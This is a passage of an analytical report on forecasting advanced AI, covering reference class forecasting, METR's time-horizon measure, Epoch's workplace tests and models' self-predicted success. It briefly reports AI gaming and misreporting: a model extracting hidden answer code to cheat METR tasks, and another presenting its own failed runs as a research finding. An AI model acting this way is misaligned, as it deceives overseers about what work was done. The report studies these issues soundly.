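Forecast dates have since moved much closer, though not steadily. According to the newsletter article *AGI Timelines*, the median date on Metaculus was 2060 in 2020 and 2031 in February 2026, so the expected wait fell from 40 years to five. FutureSearch, which tracks prominent forecasters, found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. All those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

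Forecasts still differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date for AGI as 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027 but did not define it. Without a definition, it will be hard to judge whether that prediction came true.

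The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower event, the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's most optimistic member had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They changed their forecasts after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution.

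In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it described as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this statement and is sceptical that such AI will arrive so soon.

Under Davidson's method, each year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, because another trial has failed and fewer remain. He calculated that his forecast would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if there was still no AGI by 2025. With yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 10/(X + 79), where 1/X is the assumed chance of success in the first year. This cannot exceed 12.5 percent, however easy we assume AGI to be. The Metaculus median of 2031 implies a 50 percent chance by that year, so someone who agrees with it must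 be using evidence that Davidson left out. He had offered his forecast only as a starting point, to be raised or lowered based on what AI systems could do.

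## Is AI like electricity? The dispute over what to compare it with

Outside-view forecasts like Davidson's go back to research on planning by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. They found that people underestimate the cost and length of their own projects because they concentrate on the details and neglect how similar projects turned out.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members thought they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from that stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

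Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. In transport projects, costs overran by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, not counting inflation. Since 2004 the British government has required planners to add a percentage based on such records to their estimates. For rail, adding 40 percent should give an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57 percent an 80 percent chance.

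### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of these percentages was in October 2004, for a planned tram route in Edinburgh called Line 2. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a base estimate of £255 million and 25 percent for risk and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the government's rail figures to the £255 million and found that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The reference class was 46 comparable rail projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

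Edinburgh later reported spending £776.7 million on its tram, but the city had redrawn the network by then, so this figure and the £400 million are for different lines. A fairer test starts from the December 2007 business case, which put the cost of a line from the airport to Newhaven at £449 million before any allowance for risk.

| Basis | Cost |
|---|---|
| Promoters' budget, supposedly 90% safe | £498m |
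| Rail class, 50% safe | £629m |
| Rail class, 80% safe | £705m |
| Rail class, 90% safe | £754m |
| Reported cost of a shorter line | £777m |
| Public inquiry's best estimate for the shorter line | £836m |

The line opened in 2014, three years late, and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. Even so, it cost £72 million more than the 80 percent figure. Inflation during the delay explains some of the excess, since the rail class excludes inflation. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* gives the higher estimate of £836 million because it adds items such as compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing, which the records of other projects may not include.

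Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52 percent in real terms, which would be just within the 57 percent allowance. However, dividing £776 million by £512 million, the budget at the end of contract negotiations, gives the same 52 percent overrun with no correction for inflation. That budget was for the longer line and already included £31 million for risk, so the figure probably understates the overrun.

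One rail project in five should exceed its 80 percent figure, so one tram project's overrun is not enough to show that the method is wrong. Better evidence that the allowance was too small comes from Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who compared the 2004 rail data with a larger, more recent set and found that the overrun at the 80 percent level was higher in the newer data.

The promoters of the Edinburgh tram made a bigger mistake in choosing the project's class than in setting the size of its allowance for cost overruns. British guidance treated light rail as "non-standard" civil engineering, with a starting allowance of up to 66 percent. The promoters classed the tram as "standard", which lowered the starting figure to 44 percent. That figure was based on three road projects. They then cut the allowance to 24 percent because they were managing 237 identified risks. In the final business case, they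 relied only on their own risk analysis, which allowed under £11.5 million for overruns in moving underground pipes and cables. The actual overrun was about £50 million, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*.

The promoters had also looked at seven light-rail systems in Britain and Ireland, none of which had gone more than 25 percent over budget. These systems resembled the Edinburgh tram more closely than the 46 rail projects did, but seven were too few to show how large an overrun could be. If one in five rail projects overruns by more than 57 percent, a random sample of seven has about a 21 percent chance of including none of them.

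### Three comparisons for advanced AI

Forecasters of advanced AI have no set of past cases comparable to the 46 finished projects. They disagree about what kind of event advanced AI would be, and the main candidates imply very different speeds.

| AI compared with | Expected pace of change | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies such as electricity | Decades | A few |
| Jumps in the growth rate of the whole economy | An economy that doubles within weeks or months | Two |
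| The arrival of a more capable species | Possibly very fast, with no need for people to adopt it | One |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for comparing AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that an invention changes society only after companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but factories gained little from them until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods.

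Medicine provides some support for this view. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. This is a single example picked out after the prediction failed, so it is weak evidence about other professions.

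In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the comparison with electricity but expect AI's abilities to go on improving quickly. They think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on those abilities. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test the drugs. The rapid progress covered in the next section is therefore compatible with their view.

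The best reply is that AI might improve itself before society has adapted to it. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would do little to delay that. Narayanan and Kapoor think that inventors need feedback from real use, as with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back some 20 years. The dispute depends mainly on whether AI research needs such feedback, and the history of electricity cannot settle this because electric motors did not design better motors. Kapoor and his co-authors are studying the question directly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

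The economist Robin Hanson prefers to compare AI with the two great accelerations in economic history. By his rough estimates, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and then about 70 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Electricity and computers caused no such jump, but Hanson thinks AI could, because an economy that can manufacture its own workers no longer depends on the slow growth of the human population.

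This class has only two members, and they differ greatly. *inside outside view*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar objection to comparing the internet with the invention of agriculture. Someone else could just as well compare the internet with television, and then each side can only say "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" Hanson can reply that two jumps are better evidence than none, and that a forecast based only on the industrial era assumes growth will never jump again.

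The species comparison starts from the fact that human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar, yet humans came to dominate the planet in a small fraction of the time since the two lines separated. Their rise did not depend on chimpanzees choosing to adopt them. People who favour this comparison expect advanced AI to pursue its own goals too, so they think what it can do matters much more than whether people adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They are right that companies design and test AI systems, whereas nobody designed early humans. But calling AI a tool does not settle whether people could control a system more capable than themselves, which is what the two sides disagree about.

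In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender questions whether AI belongs in any single class. She points out that the term covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation software, face matching and much else, and argues that these have never formed a coherent set of technologies. Her argument counts against forecasts about "AI" in general, but has less force against forecasts about a particular system or ability, such as a program that can do most office work.

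### What counts as an outside view

In 2005 Hanson argued about this on a mailing list with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that an outside view needs past cases that are almost independent and identically distributed, meaning nearly as alike and unconnected as tosses of one coin. The Israeli team had such cases in other curriculum projects, but AI has none. He complained that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what the answer should be, and concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive.

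Taken literally, the requirement is too strict, since rail projects are not as alike as coin tosses, and Hanson pointed out that the original research did not demand it. Yudkowsky has also suggested a looser test, under which a forecaster is drawing an analogy rather than using a reference class if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. The Edinburgh tram passes, because rail projects vary widely and it was an ordinary one. AI probably fails when compared with electricity and the steam engine, because neither could do research, although defenders of that comparison would say the difference has little effect on how fast people adopt a technology.

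Yudkowsky also objects to people using the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he concedes that this may be reasonable when repeated experiments have clearly settled the exact question. No such experiments exist for the comparisons with electricity, economic growth or a new species.

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for many things besides reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists several that he had heard in conversation:

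- extending a trend into the future
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts or markets
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a hunch that the event is unlikely

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, guessed that only a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. His lists of outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of AI timelines. He didn't object to any of the methods people called outside views, but he worried that people were using the good reputation of reference class forecasting to support hunches. He therefore asked people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. He gave Davidson's four historical classes as an example of a genuine reference class forecast.

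Some readers defended the terms. One said that the methods on the outside list are used to find patterns, while those on the inside list are used to find mechanisms, and that the difference is worth naming. Another thought it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Either suggestion would address Kokotajlo's main worry, as long as nobody treats the label as evidence that a forecast is accurate.

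### Would the proposed remedies help?

The simplest safeguard against picking a convenient class is to fix the class before anyone knows what it implies. The British government did roughly this for transport when it published its categories in 2004, but promoters of Edinburgh's tram could still argue about which category it belonged to, so the safeguard works better if someone with no stake in the project assigns the category. It is too late to do this for advanced AI, because everyone in the debate knows that comparing it to electricity suggests slow change and comparing it to a new species suggests fast change. Forecasters could still fix the class in advance for narrower questions that nobody has studied yet, such as how long hospitals will take to adopt a particular kind of software.

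Another remedy is to require many similar cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 projects, and a statistical test of which types of project belong together. Cost overruns on rail projects typically differ from their average by about 38 percentage points, so a sample of 46 projects gives that average to within about six points. With three road projects, the margin is about 17 points, nearly as large as the average road overrun. None of the three comparisons for AI has anywhere near 20 cases. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and recommends his method mainly for projects that are new to the people planning them but common elsewhere.

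If no single reference class is good enough, forecasters can combine several. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that every reference class depends on a model of how the world works, so forecasters should consult several models. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, for example, they could look at North Korean men of his age, his relatives, or dictators of small countries. Kim is the only member of what might seem the most relevant class: dictators who have nuclear weapons and saw Libya's ruler killed after he gave up his weapons programme.

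Averaging the forecasts from different reference classes gives a lower expected squared error than choosing one class at random. Suppose one class gives a 5 percent chance that AI will double the growth rate of the world economy within ten years, and another gives 50 percent. The average is 27.5 percent. If the growth rate doubles, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.90 and 0.25, or 0.58 on average, while the averaged forecast has an error of 0.53. If it does not double, the two forecasts' errors average 0.13, and the averaged forecast has an error of 0.08. The averaged forecast's error is about 0.05 lower in both cases. Choosing the better class would give a lower error still, and each side believes it has done so.

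The average also depends on how we count the classes. If we list electricity, computers and the internet separately, each with a 5 percent forecast, and add the 50 percent forecast, the average falls from 27.5 to 16 percent, though we have learned nothing new. Weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them, as Davidson did for his own forecast. David Manheim doubts that weights are the answer and thinks it is better to understand what causes the outcome. In one tournament, other forecasters predicted share prices from historical data, while he used option prices, which reflect what traders expect, and he says his Brier scores were far better. AI has no equivalent market in which traders have priced thousands of similar events.

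Direct evidence that an outside view improves accuracy comes mostly from familiar tasks. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Another group, who were first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, had expectations 20 percent lower. Their average was closer to the correct one, which has to be 50 percent, but individual students may not have predicted their own results any better. The experiment is also weak evidence about events without precedent, since thousands of students had taken the same courses before.

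Scoring past forecasts would be a more relevant test. In a later message in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson proposed collecting earlier predictions that resemble the one about AI, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Davidson suggested a similar test of his own method. Yudkowsky answered Hanson, "If the reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up". His objection is fair, because someone has to decide which old predictions resemble this one, but it is weaker if the people choosing don't know the outcomes.

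Predictions about the next few years could also test the rival comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they attach no probabilities to them, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Adding them would be easy and useful. Even then, a good score might not settle the dispute, because things could look quite normal until shortly before the economy accelerated or a laboratory built a superhuman system.

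## METR's time horizons: a capability forecast that depends on the set of tasks

Many forecasters now rely less on history than on AI's recent progress, and the record they use most comes from METR. METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

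Anyone who extends this trend into the future relies on two reference classes: the tasks METR used to measure each agent and the past models whose horizons define the trend.

### From timed workers to one number

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, the kind of model RisCanvi uses for reoffending. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

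p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b].

Here h is the time horizon, because the predicted probability of success on a task of length h is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length affects the prediction only through the ratio t/h, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 137 minutes. It succeeded 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For the curve to pass through both points, (25/137)^b must equal 1/4, so b is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

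These percentages are averages over tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only that a task takes about two hours can reasonably expect GPT-5 to succeed half the time. Knowing what the task involves would often allow a much better prediction, but the time horizon doesn't include that information.

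### Software and other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from the same three fields as its workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. In early results, the horizon for operating a computer through its graphical interface was about 100 times shorter than for software, contest mathematics or scientific questions.

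Epoch AI illustrates the size of such gaps with OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People succeeded on about 73 percent of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems of the time succeeded on just over 40 percent, so their horizon on this test was probably under two minutes. Yet AI systems could already search texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

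The choice of tasks matters within software too. In January 2026, METR (2026) compared results from its original tasks with those from a larger set that included more long ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the change. Still, a forecaster who used the trend since 2023 would have predicted progress about a quarter faster with the larger set.

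The original set contained few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of them took between one and four hours, the range that included the time horizons of the best models of 2025. If an agent succeeds at half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. A company could also noticeably lengthen its model's horizon by training the model on a few particular kinds of task.

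In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models, and says METR often had to guess how long people take to do the longest tasks. METR later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The 27-hour estimate reported in November comes from new, harder tasks.

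This makes earlier forecasts hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her original prediction, but she made that prediction when METR was still using the older tasks, so the agreement is only a rough test of her forecast.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

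Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR calls them "much 'cleaner'" than real work, which usually involves other people and has goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

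Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These ratings do not give a horizon in hours, so nobody can yet place this kind of work on the 3.6-month trend.

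Data from inside AI companies give a rough idea of how much the tidiness of tasks matters. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google.

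Naam estimated the longer horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure them. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If one request in four were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would never reach 80 percent. The factor of 33 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of messiness alone, though METR's own findings show an effect in the same direction.

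### Whose working time counts

METR times people who are new to a task, whereas employees usually know the project they are working on. METR says an expert who knows the project would probably be faster, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. If someone familiar with the project needed a third of the time, a 27-hour horizon would become nine hours.

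METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that accounting for failures would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest workers, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the others, and METR would underestimate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

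Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but it rose roughly steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while the best models' horizons were between two and 30 minutes. The longest horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025, so the effect does not explain the rapid growth since then.

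### How often the agent must succeed

Few employers would give work to an agent that fails half the time unless they could check the result quickly. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. At 99 percent, its fitted curve gives about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

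No fixed ratio between the 80 percent and 50 percent horizons holds for every model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If they do, the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by one 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is 32 percent as long as the 50 percent one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 55 minutes, a ratio of 36 percent, which fits fairly well. For GPT-5 the ratio is only 18 percent.

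METR also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. An employer would have a similar problem with an agent that passed the company's tests without doing the work.

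### Which past models define the trend

The estimated doubling time depends on how far back one looks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is about 110 days.

A forecaster therefore faces Venn's trade-off between a large class and one that closely resembles the new case. The full record since 2019 contains more models, but the early ones were trained very differently. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. This works best where a program can check the answers, as it can for most of METR's tasks. The recent trend is the better guide if companies can keep expanding this training at the same pace, but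 progress could slow if much of the gain came from a one-time increase in such training.

The endpoints alone give a slightly slower rate. An increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This calculation also mixes METR's old and new tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier models.

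METR assumes exponential growth because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

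### When an agent could do a month's work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To reach that from 27 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/27), or 2.6, times. That takes 9.5 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has for recent models, and 18 months if it doubles every seven, as it has over the whole record since 2019. Counting from November 2026, the horizon would reach a month in about September 2027 at the faster rate and about June 2028 at the slower one.

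If the horizon for some kind of work is ten times shorter, it needs another 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) to reach one month. That would take about 12 more months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. The table converts the effects of other choices into time in the same way, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Choice | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use instead of software | 100 times shorter | 24 months later |
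| OpenAI's internal tasks instead of METR's, at 80% success | 33 times shorter | 18 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50%, for GPT-5 | 5.5 times shorter | 9 months later |
| Human times wrong by the typical difference between workers | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4 months earlier or later |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier |

These delays are short because growth is fast. If the 3.6-month doubling continues in every kind of work, AI that is 100 times worse at using a computer than at writing software will use a computer as well as it now writes software in about two years.

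The weak point is the assumption that every kind of work improves at the same rate. METR found exponential growth in other domains, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Suppose some kind of work now has a horizon of 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's latest figure. That horizon would reach 167 hours in 21 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, but in 42 months if it doubled every seven. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the present horizon for that kind of work and how fast it is growing.

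### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs instead of estimating time horizons. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks based on the group's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100 percent meant Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

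*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

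In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, so someone who had used the index to choose a model for this work would have missed the gap.

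The results are compatible with a horizon of 27 hours. METR's figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on tasks with checkable answers, whereas Epoch required every part of a task to be good enough, including parts that depend on taste and judgment. A model can have a high average score and a very low success rate. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time.

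Epoch's test also has a narrow reference class, 11 tasks from one small research organisation, and the choice of tasks favours a low score. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test hard enough to be informative, but the average then describes the work that AI cannot yet do and understates how much of Epoch's work it could take over. If the group keeps removing tasks as models master them, scores could stay below 100 percent while AI takes over more of the work.

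### Why METR still uses the measure

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean an AI agent can do a professional's day of work, because METR's test tasks are tidy, come from a few fields and require little knowledge of a particular workplace.

Cotra defends the measure because it makes test results intuitive. Few people know what a rise from 40 to 60 percent on a software test means, but most can imagine the difference between an hour's work and a day's. The measure also puts models from 2019, which could do only tasks that take people seconds, on the same scale as models from 2026. An ordinary test with a fixed set of questions would have been too hard for the early models or too easy for the later ones.

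METR's best argument is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. It found that horizons grew at similar rates at 50 and 80 percent success, and ErnestScribbler's analysis supports the doubling time even though it casts doubt on the exact horizons. This is a good reason to compare how fast AI's software abilities improved in different years using this measure. To predict from the trend when AI could do a particular job, a forecaster still needs a horizon for that job. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with plots that show how well the time humans take on tasks predicts which tasks are difficult for AI, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

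Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's November update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for tasks whose results are hard to check. Work that depends on judgment may therefore have no trend to extend for some time. Anyone predicting when AI could choose Epoch's research projects must then assume that this ability will follow the software trend after some delay, and METR's data cannot yet show how long.

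## Coding agents that predict their own success

A time horizon gives an agent's average success on tasks of a certain length, but someone assigning a particular job wants to know whether the agent will finish that job. The simplest way to estimate this is to ask the agent for its probability of success before it starts. A company could use this probability, called the agent's in-advance confidence, to decide which jobs to give the agent and which to give a person.

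These estimates can be too high on average, and they can fail to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual rate over a stated set of tasks. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, usually measured by AUROC. If a model predicts an 80 percent chance of success on every task and succeeds at half of them, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points and has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.5.

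In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both in three experiments. In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely each model was to solve each task in one attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models then attempted the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

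Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models improved steadily with general ability, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. In an experiment that Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both people and language models expected to do better than they did on tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results.

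### Nine paid contracts

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their own results. Each model received nine contracts, one at a time, for one Python task each. For every contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. The prompt included the earlier contracts, the model's code and whether that code had worked.

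Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, then filled each sequence with tasks drawn at random. Each contract therefore had a 50 percent chance of being solvable. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect predictions would earn 50 cents a contract.

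The 50 percent rate applies only to this selection. The original models all solved the 271 tasks and failed the 193, so their success rates on the full set of 1,140 could be anywhere from 24 to 83 percent. If a model solves 70 percent of the full set but cannot tell which tasks it will solve, an estimate of 70 percent for every task would be calibrated on the full set but 20 points too high for the contracts. The models were told that some contracts were very challenging, but not how many, so a high estimate on the first contract may come from a reasonable but wrong choice of reference class. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the same models were also overconfident on the full set.

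By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted everything would have eight results of its own, on average four successes and four failures. If the contracts were like tasks it solves 80 percent of the time, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of succeeding at four or fewer. How far it should lower its estimate depends on how much earlier evidence supports the 80 percent. If that evidence counts as much as eight tasks, the new estimate should be (0.8 × 8 + 4)/16, or 65 percent, and if it counts as much as 100 tasks, (0.8 × 100 + 4)/108, or 78 percent.

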